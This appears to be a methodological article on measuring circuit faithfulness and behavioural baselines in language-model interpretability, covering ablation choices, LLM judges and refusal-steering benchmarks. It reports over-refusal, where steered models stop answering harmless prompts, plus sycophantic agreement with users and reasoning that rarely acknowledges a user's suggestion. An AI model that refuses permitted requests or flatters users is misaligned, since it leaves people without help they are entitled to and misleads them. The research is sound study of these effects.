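CircuitKIT marks a score as invalid if the gap between the end points is close to zero or has the wrong sign. This check would catch swapped answer tokens, but not a model that favours Mary on both prompts, though less strongly on the corrupted one.

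CircuitKIT always takes the lower end point from the corrupted run, even when the ablation sets activations to zero, so an empty circuit may not score 0. For example, if the clean LD is 3 and the corrupted LD is −3, zeroing everything might leave no preference between the names. The empty circuit would then have an LD of 0 and a score of 0.5. MIB avoids this by calculating the lower end point with the same ablation used for the circuit.

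Some measures can't exceed 1. Khadka's score is 1 − KL / KL(empty), where KL is the circuit's KL divergence from the full model and KL(empty) is the empty circuit's. Any departure from the full model's output lowers this score, even one that makes the right answer more likely. The score is negative if the circuit diverges from the full model more than the empty circuit does.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

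There are three common ways to ablate a component. Zero ablation sets its activations to zero, mean ablation uses their average over many prompts, and resampling uses the activations from one other prompt. Each leaves different information in place, which changes what the circuit must compute. Zero ablation removes the signal that an IOI sentence calls for a name, so the circuit must compute that as well as which name to predict. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves this signal, so the circuit only has to compute which name to predict.

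In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders show that a circuit's score depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit preserved 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they got this figure by ablating the heads outside it. Ablating the connections outside it instead raised the average score to nearly 150%. The score also depended on how many prompts were averaged to compute the replacement activations. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%, and larger samples gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names and so pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

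The score of a circuit that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays depends heavily on whether ablation uses average activations or those from single prompts. Mean ablation removes the athlete's identity, so a model that has lost the relevant information guesses correctly about 33% of the time. Resampling supplies another athlete's information, which pushes the model towards one particular wrong sport and reduces its accuracy to 0%. When Miller and colleagues tested the published circuit with resampling instead of mean ablation, its score also fell to zero. They don't treat this as a refutation, because the original study aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

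The choice of ablation can determine which circuit counts as correct. An earlier study tested three discovery algorithms on small transformers with built-in circuits and reported fairly weak results. It defined the correct connections with zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling, and two of them removed whole components instead of connections. When Miller and colleagues later made the definitions match, all three algorithms found every correct connection.

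Seth and colleagues later saw similar disagreements between ablations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from three related gradient-based methods all scored 1.00 when the researchers replaced the rest of the model with corrupted activations. With zero ablation, the same circuits scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. A circuit from CD-T, a method that tracks how much each component contributes to the output, scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the same two tests. But its most important components were mostly MLPs and included none of the 15 heads the researchers took from the published IOI circuit. A high score on both tests therefore didn't mean that a method had found the published mechanism.

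Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same ablation, applied to the same kind of unit. If a paper specifies its circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, the test should ablate everything outside that set at the same level of detail.

### Can faithfulness favour the worse circuit?

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this leads them to pick the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well.

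The study ran four discovery methods on 14 tasks: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and acronyms in pretrained models, and ten tasks in InterpBench's transformers. The methods were edge attribution patching (EAP); EAP-IG, a more accurate variant; ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect; and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. Each method ran with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, giving 1,680 runs. Every circuit was the same size as the published or built-in circuit for its task.

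Geng and colleagues scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 new prompts by its KL divergence from the full model. They measured its behaviour on another 100 prompts, replacing activations outside the circuit with those from three other prompts in turn. For most tasks, the behavioural score was the share of cases where the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For the greater-than task, it was how often the circuit chose a valid later year.

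They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness had the worse behavioural score. These are the rates for the pretrained models, comparing only circuits found by the same method:

| Discovery method | Misranked with resampling | Average behavioural loss in those pairs | Misranked with mean ablation | Misranked with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
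| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resampling, choosing by faithfulness score picked the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but that circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. One point is one prompt in 100, so some of these reversals could disappear with different test prompts. However, these rates count ties in the total, so they are lower than the error rate among pairs that differed.

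Part of the disagreement comes from comparing two different measures. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 51% and John 49%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence from the full model is about 0.001 for A and 0.49 for B, so A scores better on faithfulness. But A gives John the higher probability, so B scores better on behaviour, although A is arguably the better copy of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can disagree near a tie, but they still found misranking when they replaced KL. With resampling, the misranking rate was 18.0% of all pairs for KL, 17.6% for the probability difference and 16.4% for the logit difference.

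Another cause of the high rates under zero ablation is that the behavioural score always used resampling. Miller and colleagues had found that a circuit that works well with one kind of replacement may work badly with the other. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made small and large changes to published circuits without a discovery method. On the greater-than task, the misranking rate between the altered circuits was 4.4% with resampling. With zero ablation it rose to 53.4%, and the preferred circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average.

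They think misranking occurs partly because the replaced activations disturb the circuit's own computation. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs with a behavioural difference of at least half a point and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, on both the prompts used for the search and the held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. These results support their explanation, but some reversals could be luck because the search tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily the search reverses any ranking.

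The behavioural score also has limits. Geng and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. A circuit can also match a model that performs near chance, because the score counts shared wrong answers as successes. On the greater-than task, always answering "99" would again get a nearly perfect score.

Even a published circuit isn't necessarily a good benchmark for new ones. The IOI circuit matched the model's answer on 99% of test prompts, but the docstring circuit did so on only 34%, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that did better on average. When several circuits have similar faithfulness, it makes sense to compare their answers on new prompts before choosing one.

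### Empty circuits, random circuits and untrained models

Even when a circuit scores 0.9, an empty or random circuit might score nearly as well. Researchers can test this with null comparisons, which apply the same scoring to something that shouldn't contain the mechanism.

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Empty circuit | The replacement activations already produce the behaviour |
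| Random circuits of the same size | Any part of the model this large would score as well |
| Untrained model | The architecture and search method produce equally small, faithful circuits without any learning |

Normalising sets the empty circuit's score to 0 whatever its actual behaviour, so a paper should also report the empty circuit's raw LD or accuracy. In the sports example, that accuracy would be about 33% or 0%, depending on the ablation. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether a circuit with 40% accuracy has recovered most of the behaviour or almost none of it.

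Comparing a circuit with random circuits matters most when the circuit is large. Seth and colleagues used a setting that kept 70% of Llama-3.2-1B's heads and MLPs. With that setting, their IOI circuits in Llama and Gemma-2-2B both had a perfect patching score of 1.00. But the Llama circuit's raw score was 7.2 times that of a random circuit of equal size, while the Gemma circuit's was only 1.2 times, which makes Gemma's perfect score much less impressive.

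Khadka's circuits were far smaller, with 480 to 1,175 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. The program trained on 12 tasks and then searched for circuits on seven new ones without further training. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven, which rules out the possibility that any circuit of that size would be faithful. The main text doesn't give the number of random circuits used for each value.

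A random circuit is easy to beat. If a researcher picks 2% of the connections at random, there may be few complete paths from the input to the output, so the random circuit fails whatever its components do. A circuit of the same size chosen by a method that takes little compute is a harder baseline. Khadka compared the program's circuits with the connections that EAP-IG ranked highest. The program's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks, which is better evidence that its selection added something than beating a random circuit would be. Seth and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the refusal circuit scored 1.71 times as high as a random circuit but only 1.44 times as high as one chosen by the size of its weights.

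Comparing against an untrained model takes more than a faithfulness score, because a circuit can be faithful to an untrained model too. The untrained model's LD usually differs slightly between two prompts, and a search may find connections that reproduce most of that difference, so a faithfulness of 0.95 wouldn't by itself discredit the method. It is more useful to compare the raw LD gap and the number of connections needed to reach 0.95. If the trained model needs just as many connections, the small size of its circuit isn't evidence of anything it learned. Testing several untrained copies with different random weights would show how much these numbers vary by chance.

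### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned comparisons like these into statistical tests. Three are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
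- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing one from a random path added to it.

They tested six circuits, including two that Tracr compiled into transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
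| Both compiled circuits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Docstring | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Neither circuit was minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, without changing faithfulness much.

A circuit passes the equivalence test or the independence test if the data don't show a violation, so each test is easier to pass with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues note that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real violation. The equivalence test also doesn't account for how far the circuit's LD is from the model's, so a circuit would pass if its LD were 5 higher than the model's on half the prompts and 5 lower on the rest.

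The remaining two tests use random circuits. For sufficiency, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of them, at the 5% significance level. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them. They built the random circuits from complete paths between input and output, which avoids disconnected pieces. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the connections. So the IOI circuit fails all three strict tests but is far better than a random selection.

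The partial necessity test requires that removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could include any connection in the model.

This test also exposed a problem with the lower end point, which is that a fully corrupted model is not always the worst case. For IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing the whole model's, though this effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

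### What an audit would ask for

Reviewers would find these problems more easily if papers reported the same baselines. Lan and colleagues propose a system for auditing interpretability research. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a public platform at any time, guidelines would develop from those discussions, and a record would show which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. They were partly motivated by two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

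The proposal includes two tables of general guidelines for researchers. One guideline is to run the method on null baselines, such as random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights, and confirm that the results get worse. Others are to report results on random or complete samples of the data, including failures, and to patch with several kinds of prompt. No guideline in either table covers the full model's accuracy on the task. The closest item, in a separate sample checklist for patching studies, is to establish the clean and corrupted baselines before patching. A researcher could do that by recording two average logit differences, without finding out how many prompts the model gets right.

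Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Adding the model's accuracy to the checklist would still take little effort, and it would show directly whether the model performs near chance. Null baselines would show this only indirectly, if the model's circuit were no better than one from a random network.

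## What counts as a baseline for chat models, reasoning models and free-text answers?

The baselines so far come from logits at one position, and a single run of the model gives them exactly, apart from rounding. But a chat model writes whole responses, and the behaviour under study may be refusing a request or agreeing with a user, so no single token is the right answer. The researcher has to count how often the behaviour occurs in generated text, or measure a substitute using the model's probabilities.

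### Rates in sampled text

A chat model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The baseline is therefore a rate, such as the share of responses that agree with a user's false claim.

Suppose the unpatched model agrees in 30 of 100 responses and the patched model in 20 of 100. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n responses, the standard error of the difference is:

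√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error of the fall is about 6 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. Because this interval includes zero, the data don't show that the patch had an effect. With 1,000 responses from each model, the same rates would give an interval of about 6 to 14 points.

A behaviour that never appears in the sample may still exist. If its true rate is 3%, 100 responses will contain no example of it about one time in twenty.

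These calculations assume independent responses. A set of 1,000 could contain one response to each of 1,000 prompts or 100 responses to each of ten. If the model always agrees on some prompts and never on others, the second design gives only ten independent results, and the standard error of a 30% rate is about 14 points instead of 1.4. As with the logit difference (LD), resampling whole prompts when calculating the interval accounts for this.

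The rate also depends on the sampling settings. Software usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have logits 1 apart and no others compete, the model picks the higher one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 84% of the time at 0.6. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise by always picking the top token, but a behaviour that occurs in 30% of sampled responses may then never appear. The patched and unpatched runs need the same settings, and a paper should report them.

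### Testing the judge

Few researchers can read thousands of responses, so they often use an automatic judge, usually another language model. Suppose the judge catches 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 5%. If the true rate of the behaviour is 2%, then:

measured rate = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

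The measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags are false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula and states that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. False positives and false negatives can also cancel out, but with these error rates they do so only when the true rate is one third.

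*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both describe a standard correction, which solves the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02. However, the researcher has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled responses, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. With 100 labelled non-cases, uncertainty about the specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the rate. With 1,000, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points.

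The judge therefore needs its own known-answer test, on responses people have already labelled. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested WildGuard, a classifier they used to detect refusals in *PatchBench*, a benchmark for repairing safety failures in chat models. Three people labelled 202 responses, and the majority label counted as correct.

| | WildGuard: refusal | WildGuard: no refusal |
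|---|---|---|
| People: refusal | 67 | 11 |
| People: no refusal | 4 | 120 |

WildGuard's accuracy is 92.6%, but it missed 14% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 3% of the other responses. Canesse and colleagues say this bias applies equally to all the methods they compare and so doesn't affect the rankings. That may be true, but we can't tell from a table that pools all the methods.

An intervention can change the judge's error rates as well as the model's behaviour. Suppose a patch leaves the true rate at 2% but makes the responses stranger, so the judge wrongly flags 10% of responses that don't show the behaviour, up from 5%. The measured rate rises from 6.7% to 11.6%, and the patch appears to have made the behaviour much more common. The labelled set should therefore include responses from the patched model, and the labellers shouldn't know whether a response came from the patched or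 the original model.

The reported agreement between a judge model and a human also depends on how researchers count near misses. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to score descriptions of a model's internal features. They report 81.25% agreement with a human, with partial credit for near misses. The judge and the human made the same choice in 64 of 100 comparisons and opposite choices in only three. Li and colleagues also read 100 descriptions that the judge had scored 0 and attributed about 11% of these scores to the judge's mistakes.

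### Replacing free text with a contrast

Sampling takes a lot of compute when a sweep covers many components. Even for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, sampling 1,000 responses per head would mean generating 144,000. Researchers therefore often look for a contrast they can measure without generating text.

One option is to list the possible answers in the prompt, as Li and colleagues did in another experiment, where they trained models to predict the results of patching. After "Paris is the capital of", they told the model to respond with one of France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown" and nothing else. The matching prompt about Rome had the same list. This made the next token a meaningful answer in both prompts, so a patch could change it from one country to another.

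The list also changes the task, because the model no longer has to produce "France" unprompted and could reach it by ruling out the other options. Some of the computation may also run through the list, since patching a token in the list changed the answer in many cases in Li and colleagues' data. A circuit found with these prompts may not explain how the model completes the sentence without a list. Running the known-answer test with and without the list shows only whether the list makes the task easier or harder.

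A second option keeps the free text but fixes it in advance. The researcher takes two complete responses to a prompt and compares their log-probabilities:

log p(better response | prompt) − log p(worse response | prompt)

Each term is a sum over the response's tokens, as for the multi-token answers above. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used this measure on 80 pairs of human-ranked responses. Chaudhury replaced Llama-3.2-1B's activations, one layer at a time, with those from its instruction-tuned version, and concluded that the effects of preference training are concentrated in the middle layers. Patching the base model with its own activations had almost no effect, as expected.

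The sum depends heavily on response length, and Chaudhury describes no correction for it. The mean effect reported for layer 9 is about 160. If these are natural logarithms, the patch multiplied the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by e¹⁶⁰, which is hard to interpret as a change in preference. A patch that damaged the model's predictions could have a similar effect. If it lowered every token's log-probability by 4 and the worse response was 40 tokens longer, the difference would rise by 160 without any added preference for the better response. Readers can't rule this out without knowing the lengths. Reporting each response's average log-probability per token would reveal this kind of damage.

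As with an LD, a large difference doesn't mean the model would produce either response. It could assign a much higher probability to a polite refusal than to a rude one and still comply nearly every time. Only sampling responses and counting the refusals would show this.

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and developers use such scores to train chat models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for patching reward models. It uses the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt as the clean and corrupted inputs, and measures the effect as the change in score. Because a reward model outputs a single number, the researcher doesn't have to choose answer tokens.

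The baseline is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. Nadaf reports baselines of 93.5% for the model Skywork and 94.2% for the model ArmoRM on a set of diagnostic pairs. The patching used pairs from a different dataset, RewardBench, so it needs its own baseline. The average score gap between the two responses on RewardBench was 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork, depending on the quality being compared, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, so raw effects can't be compared between the two models. These averages use absolute values, so they don't show how often a model scored the preferred response lower.

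Nadaf patched every attention layer and MLP on one pair for each of three qualities. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, patching the first MLP changed the score by about 30, although the average gap for helpfulness is only 6.4. Nadaf attributes this to later layers being unable to make up for the loss of early ones. The patch may instead have damaged the model's processing, because the two responses have different words at the same positions and swapping an early layer's activations gives the model information about the wrong words. Patching from an unrelated response, like the earlier test that used a different fact, would help to distinguish these explanations.

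Analysing a reward difference can explain why a reward model scores one response higher than another, but it doesn't explain why a chat model would write the higher-scoring response. A researcher who uses the reward model to score a patched chat model's responses needs to test it like any other judge.

### Answers with and without reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researcher can skip these steps by placing the start of an answer directly after the question and reading the next-token logits. This gives a simple logit difference (LD), but the behaviour it measures may differ from what the model does when it reasons first.

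A model that has to answer immediately computes the first token of its answer in a single pass through its layers. When it reasons first, each token it writes becomes input for the next, so it can store partial results and correct mistakes. For example, it might get 27 × 64 wrong when answering immediately but reach 1,728 after writing that 27 × 60 is 1,620 and 27 × 4 is 108. A slip in the reasoning can also lead the model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given. A circuit for the immediate answer wouldn't explain why reasoning changed the result in either case.

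Measuring the LD after the reasoning has a different problem. If the text already contains "so the answer is B", the model can copy the letter. The LD will be large, but patching at that point will mostly find the components that copy the answer rather than those that computed it.

The baseline should therefore use the generation mode that the researcher wants to explain:

| Mode | Baseline | What it can explain |
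|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | LD or accuracy with no reasoning | What the model can work out in one pass |
| Free reasoning | Rate of each final answer over many samples | What the model does in normal use |
| Fixed response | Difference in next-token probabilities between two prompts | How a prompt changes the model's predictions along a given text |

Forced answers take much less compute than free reasoning, but a researcher who wants to substitute them should first run both modes on the same prompts and count how often the answers agree. Some chat templates can switch reasoning on or off, and a wrong setting causes no error, as with the template faults described earlier. The researcher should also count the responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer, because leaving them out could bias the rate towards easier questions.

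### Holding the response fixed

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion affects two reasoning models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each prompt described a real ethical dispute and asked whether its author was in the wrong. A second version of each prompt added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The letters for "yes" and "no" were in random order.

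They first measured the behaviour with free reasoning, comparing the models' final answers with judgements from an online community:

| Model | Accuracy without the suggestion | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek | 72.3% | 62.5% |

The test set has 2,500 disputes, with one response to each version. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent, Gemma's 3.6-point fall has a 95% interval of about 1 to 6 points, so it is probably not just sampling noise. But accuracy is an indirect measure of the suggestion's influence, because the suggestion always says that the author is in the wrong. This pushes the model towards the correct answer whenever the community agrees, so gains and losses partly cancel. The share of "in the wrong" answers would be a more direct baseline.

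To find out where in a response the suggestion has an effect, Im and colleagues took an existing response from the model and ran the model on it under both prompts, with and without the suggestion. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. The response is identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the prompt. They did this with responses written under each prompt. To save computation, they kept only the most likely tokens at each position, and checked that these covered at least 99.3% of the probability at 90% of positions.

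They then trained a small network to edit the activations under one prompt until the predictions matched those under the other. For DeepSeek, this removed 47.8% of the KL divergence. When they instead trained the network to reproduce the other prompt's activations, it removed only 20.4%, and for Gemma it made the predictions worse. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour, which is a reason to measure the output after any intervention.

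The edits that mattered most were often at the question itself and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Im and colleagues tested this by patching the original model at those positions, without the trained network. The score has the same form as the normalised patching effect:

recovery = 1 − (KL divergence after patching / KL divergence before patching)

Patching both groups of tokens recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the experiments, recovery was roughly 2 to 8 times as high as with the same number of random tokens. The chosen positions therefore carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the difference remains. The score also averages over the whole response, so changes in wording can improve it without affecting the final answer. To find out how often the answer changes, a researcher would have to let the patched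 model write new responses.

Im and colleagues also checked whether the models mentioned the suggestion in their reasoning. They took 500 responses per model from the version with the suggestion, searched for words such as "user" and "suggest", and read the matches. At least 4 of Gemma's responses and 113 of DeepSeek's acknowledged the suggestion, though the search could have missed responses that mentioned it in other words. Some cases were ambiguous because DeepSeek's responses sometimes seemed to confuse the user with the author of the story.

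A keyword search is a simple kind of judge, so the same test applies. The researcher could read 100 of the responses that the search didn't match. If none of them mentioned the suggestion, the true rate among unmatched responses could still be about 3%, which for Gemma would mean the search missed about 15 responses. The researcher could also run the search on responses to prompts without the suggestion, where any acknowledgement it finds must be a false positive.

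### Prompts the intervention should leave alone

A patch may change both the intended behaviour and behaviour that should have stayed the same. To detect this, the researcher needs a second baseline, on prompts where the patched and unpatched models should behave alike.

Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench around this comparison. They began with 27,870 prompts that a safe model should refuse, removed unsuitable ones, and ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. From the responses they selected 400 clear failures, 50 per model. This reverses a known-answer test by selecting prompts the model gets wrong, since there is nothing to repair if the model already refuses.

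For each failure, they had a language model write 19 variants with the same harmful aim and ten harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts copied the original's structure, and five reused its key words. A good repair should make the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues call the interventions activation patching, but all four methods steer the model by adding a direction to its activations. One of them, CAST, does so only when a prompt's activations match a certain pattern. These are its results, with the unsteered model's score first:

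| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1% → 82.5% | 98.6% → 82.4% | 66.5% → 63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 67.5% | 99.2% → 91.4% | 62.0% → 60.8% |
| Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | 68.3% → 68.2% |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | 58.4% → 57.9% |

CAST raised refusal rates by similar amounts on Qwen and Gemma, 42 and 40 points respectively, but the final rates in the first column make it look much more effective on Qwen. Without steering, Qwen already refused 40% of the harmful prompts, even though the researchers had chosen the original prompts because Qwen failed on them.

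The other two columns show why a general benchmark isn't enough. Llama's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless prompts. MMLU questions are probably too different from the harmful prompts to trigger the steering. WildGuard missed some refusals in its own test, so the true share could be larger.

The same design works for other behaviours. If a patch is meant to stop a model agreeing with false claims, the neighbouring prompts are true claims on the same subjects. An unpatched model might agree with 98% of these. If the patched model agrees with only 60%, the patch has made it less likely to agree with claims in general, rather than better at recognising false ones.
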